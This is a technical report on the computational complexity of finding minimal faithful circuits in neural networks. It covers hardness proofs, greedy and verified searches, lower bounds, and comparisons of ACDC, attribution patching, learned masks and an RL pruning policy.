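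Adolfi and colleagues also suggest that the difference partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit seems faithful on test data and then fails on other inputs. This seems to claim too much. A circuit chosen to match the network on a few inputs can fail on the rest simply because nobody checked them, and that would be true even if the global problem were easy. The result does explain why a more thorough check, or a search for circuits that would pass it, can take so much computation.

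### Small circuits in shallow networks

CLIQUE is easy when k is small. To find a triangle, for example, one can test every set of three vertices. Circuit discovery might likewise be hard only when the circuit is large or the network is deep. If so, researchers could avoid the problem by looking for small circuits in shallow networks.

Parameterized complexity studies whether a hard problem can be solved efficiently when some feature of it, such as the circuit's size, is small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in at most f(p) · n^c steps, where p is the chosen feature, n is the size of the input (here, the network), and c is a constant that doesn't depend on p. The function f can grow very fast, but it depends only on p, so for a fixed p the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

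Suppose we want a circuit of p = 20 neurons in a network of n = 10,000. An algorithm that took 2^p · n steps would need about 10^10 steps, which is manageable. Testing every set of 20 neurons would require about 4 × 10^61 tests, and doubling the size of the network would multiply that number by about a million.

W[1]-hardness is this theory's counterpart to NP-hardness. A problem that is W[1]-hard for some feature is not fixed-parameter tractable for that feature unless the classes FPT and W[1] are equal, and most researchers believe they are not. CLIQUE is W[1]-hard when the feature is k.

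This result extends to circuits through the network built from a graph. However large the graph, the network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1. The output neuron's bias and the size and width of the circuit depend only on k. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that circuit discovery is W[1]-hard even when all of these features are small at once, for both local and global faithfulness. Finding the smallest circuit can therefore be hard even in a shallow network, because the network can still be very wide.

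Finding the smallest circuit is fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the total number of neurons, or the network's depth and width together. But the algorithm tests every subset of neurons, so it is practical only for networks with a few dozen neurons.

### Counting circuits

If faithful circuits of nearly the smallest size were very common, a crude search might often find one. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to count them. In the network built from a graph, each clique of k vertices corresponds to exactly one faithful circuit within the size limit, and no smaller circuit is faithful, so counting these circuits is the same as counting the graph's cliques of that size.

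The class #P contains the problem of counting the valid proofs for any question in NP. Counting the proofs is at least as hard as answering the yes-or-no question, because the answer is no exactly when the count is zero. Computer scientists believe that counting is usually much harder, and that #P is harder even than Σ2p. Adolfi and colleagues prove that counting the circuits within a size limit is #P-complete for local faithfulness and #P-hard for global faithfulness. Researchers therefore have no efficient general way to learn in advance how many acceptable circuits a network contains.

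### Settling for a circuit that is nearly the smallest

A researcher might accept a circuit that is guaranteed to be almost as small as possible. The proofs rule out only some guarantees of this kind.

An efficient algorithm might guarantee a circuit with at most d more neurons than the smallest one, with the same d for every network. Adolfi and colleagues list this as impossible unless P = NP. We can see why by replacing each vertex neuron in the network built from a graph with a chain of d + 1 neurons, all of which must be present for the vertex to count.

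With d = 10 and k = 3, the circuit for a triangle has 33 + 3 + 2 = 38 neurons. If the graph has no triangle, any three edges involve at least four vertices, so the smallest circuit has at least 44 + 3 + 2 = 49 neurons. An algorithm that always came within ten neurons of the minimum would return at most 48 neurons if there is a triangle and at least 49 if there isn't, so we could tell from the size of its circuit whether the graph contains a triangle. The same argument works for every k.

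Another possible guarantee is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, a family of algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, though getting closer takes more computing time. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no such scheme exists for circuits unless P = NP. They reduce from VERTEX COVER, the problem of finding the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph. From a graph with E edges, they build a network whose smallest circuit has 2E + 2 more neurons than the smallest cover has vertices. For graphs in which no vertex has many edges, a circuit close to the minimum would therefore give a cover close to the minimum. Earlier work had shown that VERTEX COVER on these graphs has no approximation scheme unless P = NP.

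This proof requires every neuron in a circuit, except the input neuron, to receive a connection from another neuron in the circuit. The vertex neurons all output 0 on the input used in the proof, so zero-ablating one changes nothing. Without this requirement, a circuit could leave out all the vertex neurons and still be faithful.

Neither result rules out an efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, say, twice as large as the smallest. The networks in the VERTEX COVER proof could not rule one out, because if every vertex has at least one edge, the whole network is less than twice the size of its smallest circuit. An algorithm could then meet the guarantee by returning the whole network.

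For some related problems, Adolfi and colleagues do rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor, assuming that FPT and W[1] differ. One of these is circuit patching, where the task is to find the smallest set of neurons that can make the network produce its output for input y. The chosen neurons take their values from y, and all the others take theirs from a different input, x. This is closer than zero ablation to the resample ablation that researchers use on language models, so the difficulty is not limited to zero ablation.

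### The same problem for input features

Researchers had studied a similar question about inputs before anyone proved these results about circuits. A sufficient reason for a prediction is a set of input features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, a journal's automated editor rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason if the editor would reject any paper that had both.

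Barceló and colleagues proved that the difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient reason depends on the kind of model. It takes polynomial time for a single perceptron, a model that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The problem is NP-complete for a generalised form of decision tree and Σ2p-complete for multilayer perceptrons. So even for one prediction, the input problem is as hard as the global circuit problem, because one must check every possible value of the features left out, whereas checking a circuit on one input takes a single run.

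Adolfi and colleagues strengthen part of this result by showing that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with only one hidden layer. The ten-neuron example illustrates this if we remove its input neuron and treat the four vertex neurons as inputs, all equal to 1. The smallest sufficient reason for the output is then the triangle's vertices, a, b and c.

Combining simple models can also make the problem harder. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), Bassan, Amir and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time for a single linear model and is NP-complete for a single decision tree. For ensembles of either kind, which decide by voting, the problem is Σ2p-complete. Ensembles of linear models are hard to explain even when they contain just two models, but ensembles with a small number of decision trees allow efficient algorithms for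 several kinds of explanation.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) considers removing inputs from a system altogether, such as a sensor from a controller. The remaining inputs must determine the system's original response in every permitted situation. Simas proves that, for a system described by a compact program, even checking whether one particular input can be removed is hard. The problem is coNP-complete, which means that there is a short proof if the input is needed (two situations that differ only in that input and need different responses), but there may be none if it can be removed.

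The proof builds a system by adding one extra input to an arbitrary logical formula. When the extra input is 0, the system always accepts, and when it is 1, the system accepts only if the formula is true. The extra input is therefore unnecessary exactly when the formula is a tautology. Since there are no alternative sets to choose between, the only difficulty is confirming that deleting this one input is safe.

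Choosing among alternatives adds difficulty only when some combinations of input values never occur. Simas proves that if every combination can occur, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set, which contains every input that ever affects the response. Otherwise, there can be several. For example, if two sensors always agree, the system can do without either one but not both. Deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most a given size is then Σ2p-complete.

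The uniqueness result does not hold for circuits. It requires that if two sets of inputs are each sufficient, the inputs they share are sufficient too. In the ten-neuron network, the triangle circuit and the circuits containing cd are all faithful, but the neurons they share are not enough to produce the output.

Simas also tested a decision tree that classifies handwritten digits from images divided into 16 blocks. On 510 held-out inputs, 11 blocks were enough to preserve every prediction, and five different sets of 11 worked. When Simas allowed all 4^16 possible inputs, 15 blocks were necessary, and only one set of 15 worked. Simas could compare regions of inputs instead of testing each input, because each of the tree's 121 leaves covers a whole region. A problem that is hard for arbitrary systems can therefore be manageable for a model with a helpful structure.

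### How far the hardness results reach

The proofs show that no efficient algorithm works for every network, but they use networks with weights chosen by hand to encode graphs and formulas. Trained networks might be easier. People have solved large instances of other NP-hard problems exactly. Eurasia Review describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter route exists, after computations equivalent to about 85 years on a single computer. Most of the effort went into excluding alternatives, and proving that a circuit is the smallest also requires excluding alternatives.

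Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier. Redundancy, for instance, could make faithful circuits easier to find, although it would also leave researchers with more competing explanations. They think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary or inconsistent with one another. That evidence is fairly weak, because it shows that current methods have trouble with trained networks, but not that every efficient method would.

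They also sketch an argument that, under further conjectures, the problem remains hard even for algorithms that may err on a small number of cases. Even if this argument holds, it would not rule out a method that works well on the networks people train, which are a tiny and unusual fraction of all possible networks.

The proofs also use a specific test and a specific kind of network, the multilayer perceptron. They count neurons, whereas many studies of language models count attention heads or connections. Transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in transformers. The results are less relevant to graphs of heads and whole layers.

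The main proofs also use binary outputs. Before the final threshold, the full ten-neuron network has a total of 2 and the triangle circuit has a total of 1, so a researcher comparing these totals would say that the circuit recovers only half of the network's score. Allowing a tolerance doesn't necessarily make the problem easier, since requiring a total of at least 1 would give exactly the same problem. But a different measure or tolerance could change which circuits count as faithful, and Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate agreement between outputs for future work.

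Their results for weaker forms of minimality are incomplete:

| Task | Agreement on a given input | Agreement on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a faithful circuit has at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | Polynomial time | Open |

The middle row matters because the argument from testable predictions requires only subset-minimality. Finding a subset-minimal circuit within a size limit is NP-hard, but Adolfi and colleagues do not settle how hard it is to find one without a limit. For a single input and a monotone faithfulness test, removing neurons one at a time until any further removal would fail the test produces a subset-minimal circuit in polynomial time. The problem without a size limit is therefore open for a single input only when the test is not monotone, as in the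 XOR network.

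## The reply that a weaker guarantee is enough

Most of the hardness proofs concern the smallest circuit, which researchers may not need. The argument from testable predictions, for example, requires only a circuit that contains no smaller faithful one. One response to the proofs is therefore to guarantee a weaker property that an algorithm can reach with a manageable number of tests. But the easiest such property to guarantee gives researchers very little information, and the most useful one requires a monotone faithfulness test, which ordinary ablation doesn't provide.

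### One breaking point in a few tests

Adolfi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, meaning a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful. The algorithm first puts the neurons in some order. Removing them one at a time in that order would give a sequence of circuits, from the whole network to the empty circuit. The whole network is faithful and the empty circuit is not, so somewhere in the sequence, removing one more neuron makes a faithful circuit unfaithful.

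The algorithm finds such a place by binary search. It tests the circuit halfway along, continues in the later half if that circuit is faithful and in the earlier half if it isn't, and stops when it has two neighbouring circuits, one faithful and one not. It returns the faithful circuit and the breaking point, which is the neuron that separates the two. For a network of 10,000 neurons this takes at most 14 tests.

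The ten-neuron network from the previous section shows how weak the guarantee is. A circuit in this network is faithful if it keeps at least three of the edge neurons ab, ac, bc and cd, along with the vertex neurons at their ends. The smallest faithful circuit has eight neurons. Suppose we order the eight removable neurons as d, cd, a, b, c, ab, ac, bc. The first test removes the first four neurons and fails, the second removes d and cd and passes, and the third removes d, cd and a and fails. The algorithm returns the minimum circuit, with neuron a as its breaking point.

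If the order begins with a, d, cd, b instead, all three tests fail and the algorithm returns the entire network. This answer is correct because removing a breaks the network, but the circuit still contains d and cd, which do nothing.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest choosing the order with a heuristic, such as using gradients to estimate which neurons matter least. A good order can make the circuit smaller, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee. The researcher still learns only that the circuit works on its own and that ablating one particular neuron will break it. The same method works for circuit patching.

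### Removing components one at a time

Hadad and colleagues study slower searches with stronger guarantees. The simplest is a greedy pass, which starts with the whole network, tries removing each component once, and keeps every removal that leaves the circuit faithful. This takes n tests for a network with n components.

A single pass can leave unneeded components in the circuit, because a component that can't be removed at first may become removable later. Suppose three components add 10, −4 and 3 to the output, for a total of 9, and a circuit is faithful if its output is within 3 of that total. The pass tries the −4 first and keeps it, because removing it would give 13. It then removes the 3, which gives 6, and keeps the 10, because removing it would leave −4. The pass ends with 10 and −4, but the −4 can now be removed, since 10 alone is within 1 of the original total.

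The remedy is to repeat the pass until it removes nothing, which produces a locally minimal circuit. In the worst case each pass removes only one component, so the number of tests is n + (n − 1) + … + 1, or n(n + 1)/2. For a network with 34 components, the binary search needs at most six tests, a single pass needs 34, and repeated passes need up to 595.

If the faithfulness test is monotone, meaning that adding components never makes a passing circuit fail, even a single pass reaches subset-minimality. Hadad and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the pass ends with a circuit C that contains a smaller faithful circuit C′. Then some component c is in C but not in C′. When the algorithm tried to remove c, the remaining components failed the test, so c stayed. But those components included all of C′, which passes, so under a monotone test they would have passed too.

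The guarantee is useful because it covers every combination of removals after only n tests, but it doesn't bound the circuit's size relative to the minimum. In the previous section's clique example, the test is monotone, yet a greedy pass could end with 137 neurons when 57 would be enough.

### Making the test monotone

Ordinary tests are not monotone, because components can push the output in opposite directions. In the example with three components, the component that contributes 10 passes by itself. Adding the one that contributes 3 brings the output to 13, which fails, and adding the third makes the circuit pass again.

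Trained language models contain opposing components too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how a Qwen model infers a task from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 attention heads preserved about 60 percent of the effect under study, and a set of 189 heads did better on its own than the complete model. Adding the remaining heads back must therefore lower performance at some point. On balance, the late heads outside the named circuit reduce performance. A test that requires a minimum score can fail to be monotone because adding such heads to a circuit just above the threshold can push it below.

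Hadad and colleagues propose a different test. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every input in a region Z. It must also do so whatever values the ablated components take, provided that the full network could produce those values on some input in a second region, Z′. They prove that this test is monotone under two conditions:

- Z′ contains all of Z.
- The activations on Z′ are closed under concatenation. If one input in Z′ gives certain values to some components, and another input gives certain values to other components, then a single input in Z′ must produce both sets of values at once.

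Under these conditions, adding a component c to a circuit that passes can't increase the largest error. While c was ablated, the test covered every value c could take on inputs in Z′. Once c is in the circuit, it takes its value on the current input, which is in Z and therefore in Z′, so the test had already covered that value. Closure ensures that the test had also covered that value in combination with every permitted value of the components still ablated. Adding c can therefore only narrow the range of possible outputs.

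However, the closure condition is very demanding. Two neurons that always have equal values violate it, because no input makes one high and the other low. Read literally, it also fails in almost any network with more than one layer. The first layer's values determine the second's, so no input can pair one image's first-layer values with different second-layer values from another image. Hadad and colleagues report no check of the condition in their trained networks, so their proof of subset-minimality doesn't clearly apply to the circuits they found. One solution would be to let each ablated component vary independently, over a range wide enough to include any value it could take while the others vary. That test would be monotone but stricter, and the circuits that passed it would probably be larger.

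### A lower bound on the smallest circuit

With a monotone test, one can also bound the size of the minimum circuit without finding it. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets, which under such a test are sets of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness.

Every faithful circuit must contain a member of each blocking set. If a circuit contained no member of some blocking set, it would lie within what remains of the network after that set is removed, and the remainder would then pass too. Conversely, any set that contains a member of every blocking set is faithful. If it weren't, the components outside it would form a blocking set, and it would contain no member of that one. The minimum circuit is therefore the minimum hitting set, the smallest set that contains a member of every blocking set.

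Listing all the blocking sets is usually impossible, but a partial list still gives a lower bound on the size of a minimum circuit. The circuit must include at least one element from every set on the list, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does (the smallest hitting set). If that hitting set is also faithful, it is a minimum circuit.

The ten-neuron network is monotone and small enough to work through. Every circuit must include the input and output neurons, so we try removing only the other eight, first one at a time and then in pairs. We can skip any pair that contains a neuron already known to be a blocking set.

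| Removals tried | Blocking sets found | Smallest hitting set, with input and output | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 single neurons | {a}, {b} and {c} | a, b, c: 5 neurons | No |
| 10 pairs from d, ab, ac, bc and cd | All except {d, cd} | a, b, c, ab, ac, bc: 8 neurons | Yes |

The first row shows that no faithful circuit has fewer than five neurons. In the second row, every pair of edge neurons is a blocking set, so a circuit can leave out at most one of the four. If it leaves out cd, it can also leave out d. If it leaves out any other edge neuron, it needs d, which makes nine neurons. The triangle circuit is therefore the minimum. Showing this took 18 removals and two tests of hitting sets, whereas we would otherwise have to check 256 circuits.

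Finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle large instances well. The method also needs far fewer faithfulness tests than a search through every circuit, which matters when each test takes a lot of compute.

Lower bounds are rare in research on circuits. Oskin, for example, describes every circuit size in *Through the Looking Glass* as an upper bound, because the search looks for small circuits but doesn't prove that they are the smallest. Adding a lower bound would show how much smaller a circuit might still get.

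Without a monotone test, the method can appear to prove a wrong minimum. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 from the full network changes the output. The method would therefore list five blocking sets of one component each, take all five components as the hitting set, find that they are faithful together, and report a minimum of five, even though the smallest faithful circuit is v1 alone.

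### Experiments on four image networks

Hadad and colleagues tried their algorithms on networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and on one that estimates control values for a taxiing aircraft from images of a runway (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the digit network and filters in the others, where each filter detects one kind of pattern across the whole image.

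The first experiment compared the sampled and verified searches from the report's first section, using a single greedy pass with zero ablation. The sampled search tests each circuit only on a batch of three images, while the verified search requires a proof covering every slightly altered version of those images. To get this proof, the researchers joined the network to a copy of itself reduced to the circuit, fed both the same input, and used the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. "Robust" in the table means the circuit stays within the tolerance on all the altered images.

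| Task | Components in the network | Sampled test: size | Robust | Time | Verified test: size | Robust | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 100% | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 100% | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 100% | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 100% | 180 s |

(The digit network's layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34, although Hadad and colleagues also give its total as 31.)

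The verified circuits are all robust by construction, so their size is the informative result. On CIFAR-10, they had on average fewer than three more filters than the sampled circuits, although the search took about 13,000 times as long. On average, the verified digit circuits contained all but about one of the sampled circuits' neurons, plus about four others.

The extra size depends on how much the images can change. When each pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.005, the verified circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. At 0.05 they averaged 28.8, which is most of the network, and none of the sampled circuits was robust. The matching requirement made a similar difference. The circuits in the table, which average 15.8 neurons, keep the score of the correct digit within 2 of its original value. Keeping the scores of all ten digits within 4 took an average of 28.1 neurons.

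These results concern robustness, not minimality. Zero ablation doesn't meet the conditions for a monotone test, and the algorithm made only one pass, so the circuits in the table may not even be locally minimal.

A second experiment let the ablated components take any values they could have on slightly altered versions of the same image. The digit circuits were smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation, even though allowing a range of values seems stricter than using a single replacement value. This is probably because values from a nearly identical image are close to the original ones, whereas zero may be far away. When Hadad and colleagues widened the range of alterations from 0.005 to 0.05, the average size rose from 11.3 to 23.2.

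At a range of zero, every ablated component would keep its original value, so even an empty circuit would pass. Researchers normally ablate components to remove their information about the task, but a component that takes its value from an almost identical image keeps most of that information. A small circuit in this test may therefore show only that the other components hardly vary near one image, and those components could still be essential to recognising it.

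The minimality experiment combined both requirements and used only the digit network, with 50 single images. Hadad and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 0.01 in the input and 0.012 in the images that supplied replacement values. They searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. A network of 34 neurons has 6,579 such sets, and although the search skipped some of them, each image required thousands of calls to the verifier. The researchers divided these calls among 14 parallel processes.

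No circuit was smaller than the lower bound. In some runs the greedy circuit met the bound, and some of the hitting sets passed the faithfulness test. Hadad and colleagues plot these results but don't say how many runs met the bound, so the experiment shows that a greedy pass can reach the minimum but not how often. Even the exact matches prove minimality only if the test was monotone. One search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. The binary search was the fastest of the three algorithms and found the largest circuits. The greedy pass took longer and found smaller ones, and the search for hitting sets was slowest.

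Scaling any of this to language models would be difficult. On CIFAR-10, the greedy pass took about 41 seconds per filter. At that speed, one pass over the roughly 32,000 connections that Conmy and colleagues searched in GPT-2 small would take about 15 days. It would actually take much longer, because each test would involve a far larger network, and Hadad and colleagues list transformers among the major challenges for current verifiers. Blocking sets scale even worse, since even with only GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads as components, there are about 498,000 sets of up to three. Hadad and colleagues expect the method to apply more widely as verifiers improve.

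Researchers can also prove properties unrelated to size. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit will stay the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The method repeatedly makes random deletions from the dataset and abstains on components where it can't give the guarantee. The resulting circuits were also more compact than those from the standard methods tested, but the guarantee covers only their stability, so smaller faithful circuits may exist.

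### Handing the problem to exact solvers

A researcher who wants the true minimum could instead use an existing solver. Adolfi and colleagues suggest satisfiability solvers for finding circuits that must match the network on a given input, but they don't test this on trained networks.

Integer programming, which optimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole-number variables, is a similar option. For the ten-neuron network, we can give each removable neuron a variable y that is 1 if the circuit keeps it and 0 otherwise. The program is then to minimise the sum of all eight variables, subject to

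y_ab + y_ac + y_bc + y_cd ≥ 3,

with the further constraint that an edge neuron's variable can't exceed that of either vertex neuron at its ends. The solution is the triangle circuit. A trained network would need a much larger program, because each neuron's value depends on which earlier neurons the circuit keeps, and the constraints would have to follow those values through every layer.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, applied integer programming to three language models: GPT-2 small, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a Gemma model with two billion. However, they solved an easier problem. They first gave each connection e a score a(e), which uses gradients to estimate its contribution to the behaviour. The solver then chose at most k connections to maximise the total score,

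Σ a(e) x_e, subject to Σ x_e ≤ k,

where x_e is 1 if the circuit includes e. Other constraints ensured that the chosen connections formed a connected circuit from input to output. The solver never tested whether a circuit was faithful, and it took the size limit as given instead of looking for the smallest circuit that would work.

The usual greedy method builds a circuit backwards from the output by adding the connections with the highest scores. Integer programming found circuits with significantly higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues used the CMD score from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, which measures the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes. For IOI in GPT-2 small, their best combination of methods reduced the CMD score from 0.0308 to 0.0294. Across six model-task pairs, it improved the score on four and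 worsened it on two. They also report that the solver scales poorly with the number of connections, and they left out the largest of the benchmark's four models because of the computation required.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores don't accurately reflect which connections matter. Adding the scores is probably part of the problem, because a sum can't represent two connections that cancel each other or can substitute for each other. Even an exact solver can return a poor circuit if its objective is inaccurate. Optimizing faithfulness itself would settle the question, but faithfulness is harder to encode.

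For now, testing every subset is the more direct exact method on language models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) did this for IOI with a pool of 14 attention heads, which has 16,384 subsets, but each additional head doubles that number.

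## The reply that heuristic pruning comes close enough

Testing every subset works for about a dozen attention heads, but a language model's graph can have tens of thousands of connections. Most researchers therefore use heuristics, fast methods that often give good results without guaranteeing them. Sun gives the usual justification that exact search is intractable and approximations work well in practice. In a Gemma model with more than 79,000 connections, Sun ranked components by their individual effects and kept the top 200.

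The hardness proofs don't rule out this reply, because they don't show that the networks people train are hard cases. But keeping a fixed number of components can't identify the smallest faithful circuit, since it doesn't test whether fewer would be enough. Other heuristics do take faithfulness into account, in different ways and with very different amounts of computation.

### ACDC

The algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, ACDC (short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole graph and makes one pass through it, from the output back to the input:

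1. Sort the components so that each one comes after every component that reads from it. The output comes first.
2. Take the next component and go through its incoming connections one by one.
3. For each connection, replace the value it carries with its value on an altered prompt, and measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the full model's.
4. If this distance has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

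If G is the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without the connection, ACDC removes the connection when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a component has already lost all its outgoing connections, it can't affect the output, so its incoming connections go too.

The threshold τ limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions, with 1,377 connections in its graph. At τ = 0.005 it kept 258 connections, and the final divergence was 0.33. At τ = 0.095 it kept 34, and the divergence was 1.2. If each of the 1,119 removals at the lower threshold had added almost 0.005, the divergence would have reached about 5.6. The actual figure was much lower, but researchers can only find that out by measuring the finished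 circuit. ACDC therefore doesn't guarantee that its circuit is faithful within a chosen tolerance, let alone minimal.

ACDC still improved on careful manual work. Other researchers had identified eight attention heads for the documentation task, and the circuit that includes every connection among them has 464. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC optimise the score difference between right and wrong answers instead of the divergence, it found a circuit with 98 connections that was better on both measures.

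### Attribution scores

ACDC needs a separate forward pass, or run of the model, for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all the connections at once. They run the model on the original prompt and on the altered one, then compute gradients with a single backward pass. If a connection carries the value e on the original prompt and e′ on the altered one, its score is

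|(e′ − e) · ∂L/∂e|,

where L measures performance on the task. The gradient ∂L/∂e describes how L responds to a small change in the value that the receiving component reads, and multiplying by e′ − e extends this to the full change. The researchers average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the k connections with the highest averages. They call the method edge attribution patching (EAP).

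The savings are large, though Syed and colleagues overstate them when they write that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. ACDC tests each connection at most once, so the number of passes grows at most quadratically.

The estimates are rough. On the documentation task, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the effects they measured by actually replacing each value. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and on average the scores were about twice the measured effects. When they changed the value gradually in some of the worst cases, its effect levelled off along the way. For example, suppose the performance measure changes by s − s²/2 when the value has moved a fraction s of the way from e to e′. The slope at the start is 1, so the score is 1, but the full change is only 0.5.

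A later version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two inputs. In this example the average slope is 0.5, which is exactly right. The match is less exact in a real network, because EAP-IG moves the whole input and not just one connection. Averaging also solves a problem with the divergence that ACDC uses. This divergence is zero when nothing has been ablated and can't be negative, so its gradient there is zero too. Plain EAP would therefore give every connection a score of zero, which EAP-IG avoids by also taking gradients at other points.

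Neither version runs the circuit it selects, so neither guarantees any grade of minimality. A researcher who wants a quasi-minimal circuit can use the scores to order the components for the binary search described in the previous section.

### Learned masks

Another approach is to choose all the components together. Conmy and colleagues adapted an earlier method, subnetwork probing, which gives each component a weight m between 0 and 1. During the search, the component outputs a mixture of its original value and its value on the altered prompt:

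m · (original value) + (1 − m) · (altered value).

Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to minimise the divergence from the full model plus a penalty of λ times the number of components kept. Finally, each weight is rounded to 0 or 1. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), by Bhaskar and colleagues, applies the same general idea to connections.

A circuit C that minimised the objective D(C) + λ|C|, where D(C) is its divergence from the full model and |C| is its size, would be a minimum circuit for the tolerance D(C). Any smaller circuit with the same or lower divergence would have a lower total. But gradient descent can settle on a worse solution, and rounding can change the circuit's behaviour, so the method doesn't guarantee a minimum circuit. Researchers also can't set the tolerance directly, so they have to try different values of λ. Conmy and colleagues tried more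 than 30, from 0.01 to 250.

Unlike ACDC, learned masks let a component return if its weight rises again later in the search. This flexibility also means the search may construct a circuit that the model doesn't really have. To test this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled a trained model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then searched it for circuits that matched the original model. Every method did better on the trained model, but learned masks still made some progress on the scrambled one, particularly with zero ablation. They took this as a sign that masks are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

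### A pruning policy that transfers between tasks

All these methods start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train one policy that prunes GPT-2 small for many behaviours. EAP-IG first selects the 3,000 highest-scoring of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. At each step the policy can stop, remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, or remove every remaining connection out of one component. Removals are permanent, and measuring the result takes a single forward pass, however many connections were removed.

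The reward is the change in

a(1 − k/K) − b · max(0, f* − f),

where k is the number of connections left, K = 3,000, f is the circuit's faithfulness (1 for a perfect match and 0 for the empty circuit), and f* is a target set for each behaviour. The weight b is much larger than a. Apart from discounting and a small penalty for wasted moves, the rewards in a run add up to the difference between the final and initial values of this expression. The policy therefore does best by reaching the target with as few connections as possible. The ideal result would be the minimum circuit within the 3,000 candidates, but training doesn't guarantee it, and a smaller circuit might use connections that EAP-IG excluded.

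Khadka trained the policy on four versions each of IOI, the year-comparison task and the documentation task, for a total of 12 behaviours. The policy also found fairly faithful circuits for seven behaviours it had not been trained on, and brief further training on each behaviour improved most of these circuits.

The policy kept useful connections that the attribution ranking it was given had undervalued. Khadka compared its circuits with circuits of the same size built from the highest-scoring connections, and the policy's were at least as faithful on nine of ten behaviours. Between 30 and 50 percent of the connections in the policy's circuits were absent from the score-based ones, and removing them lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten behaviours.

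### How the methods compare

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC by how well each recovered circuits people had found by hand. EAP did best on two of three tasks, and ACDC with the divergence measure did best on the third. On the documentation task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone, so they recommended combining the two methods.

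Khadka instead compares how many connections each method needs to reach a faithfulness of 0.9. For ACDC, Khadka tried three thresholds and took the smallest circuit that qualified. For EAP-IG, the table shows the better of two versions, one scored by task performance and one by divergence. A greedy procedure builds the EAP-IG circuits by adding high-scoring connections. The policy's results for the last seven behaviours include the further training.

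| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Comparing years | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Python documentation | 502 | 2,000 | 725 (reaches 0.89) |
| Gendered pronouns | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Acronyms | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | None up to 3,000 | 290 |
| Opposite syllogism | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |
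| Capital cities | None (best 0.72) | 3,000 | 650 (reaches 0.89) |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 2,000 | 700 |

ACDC found the smallest circuit for eight of the ten behaviours. (Khadka reports nine, but EAP-IG's acronym circuit is slightly smaller.) So although ACDC did worse at recovering hand-found circuits in 2023, it does much better when the aim is a small faithful circuit. It needs between about 3,400 and 20,000 forward passes for each behaviour, while EAP-IG needs very few. The policy takes about 2,500 passes, but its further training takes roughly 40,000 more for each new behaviour, and its original training took about 600,000.

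The comparison is somewhat unfair to the policy, because many of its circuits are more faithful than ACDC's. Its IOI circuit scores 0.96, compared with 0.90 for ACDC's, and some of the extra connections may account for the difference. The EAP-IG sizes are also round numbers, so a slightly smaller circuit might have qualified.

Even so, the table shows that some attribution circuits are far from minimal. The smallest faithful circuit can't be larger than the one ACDC found, so EAP-IG's circuit for opposite syllogisms is at least 12 times larger than necessary. How close ACDC's circuit is to the minimum remains unknown.

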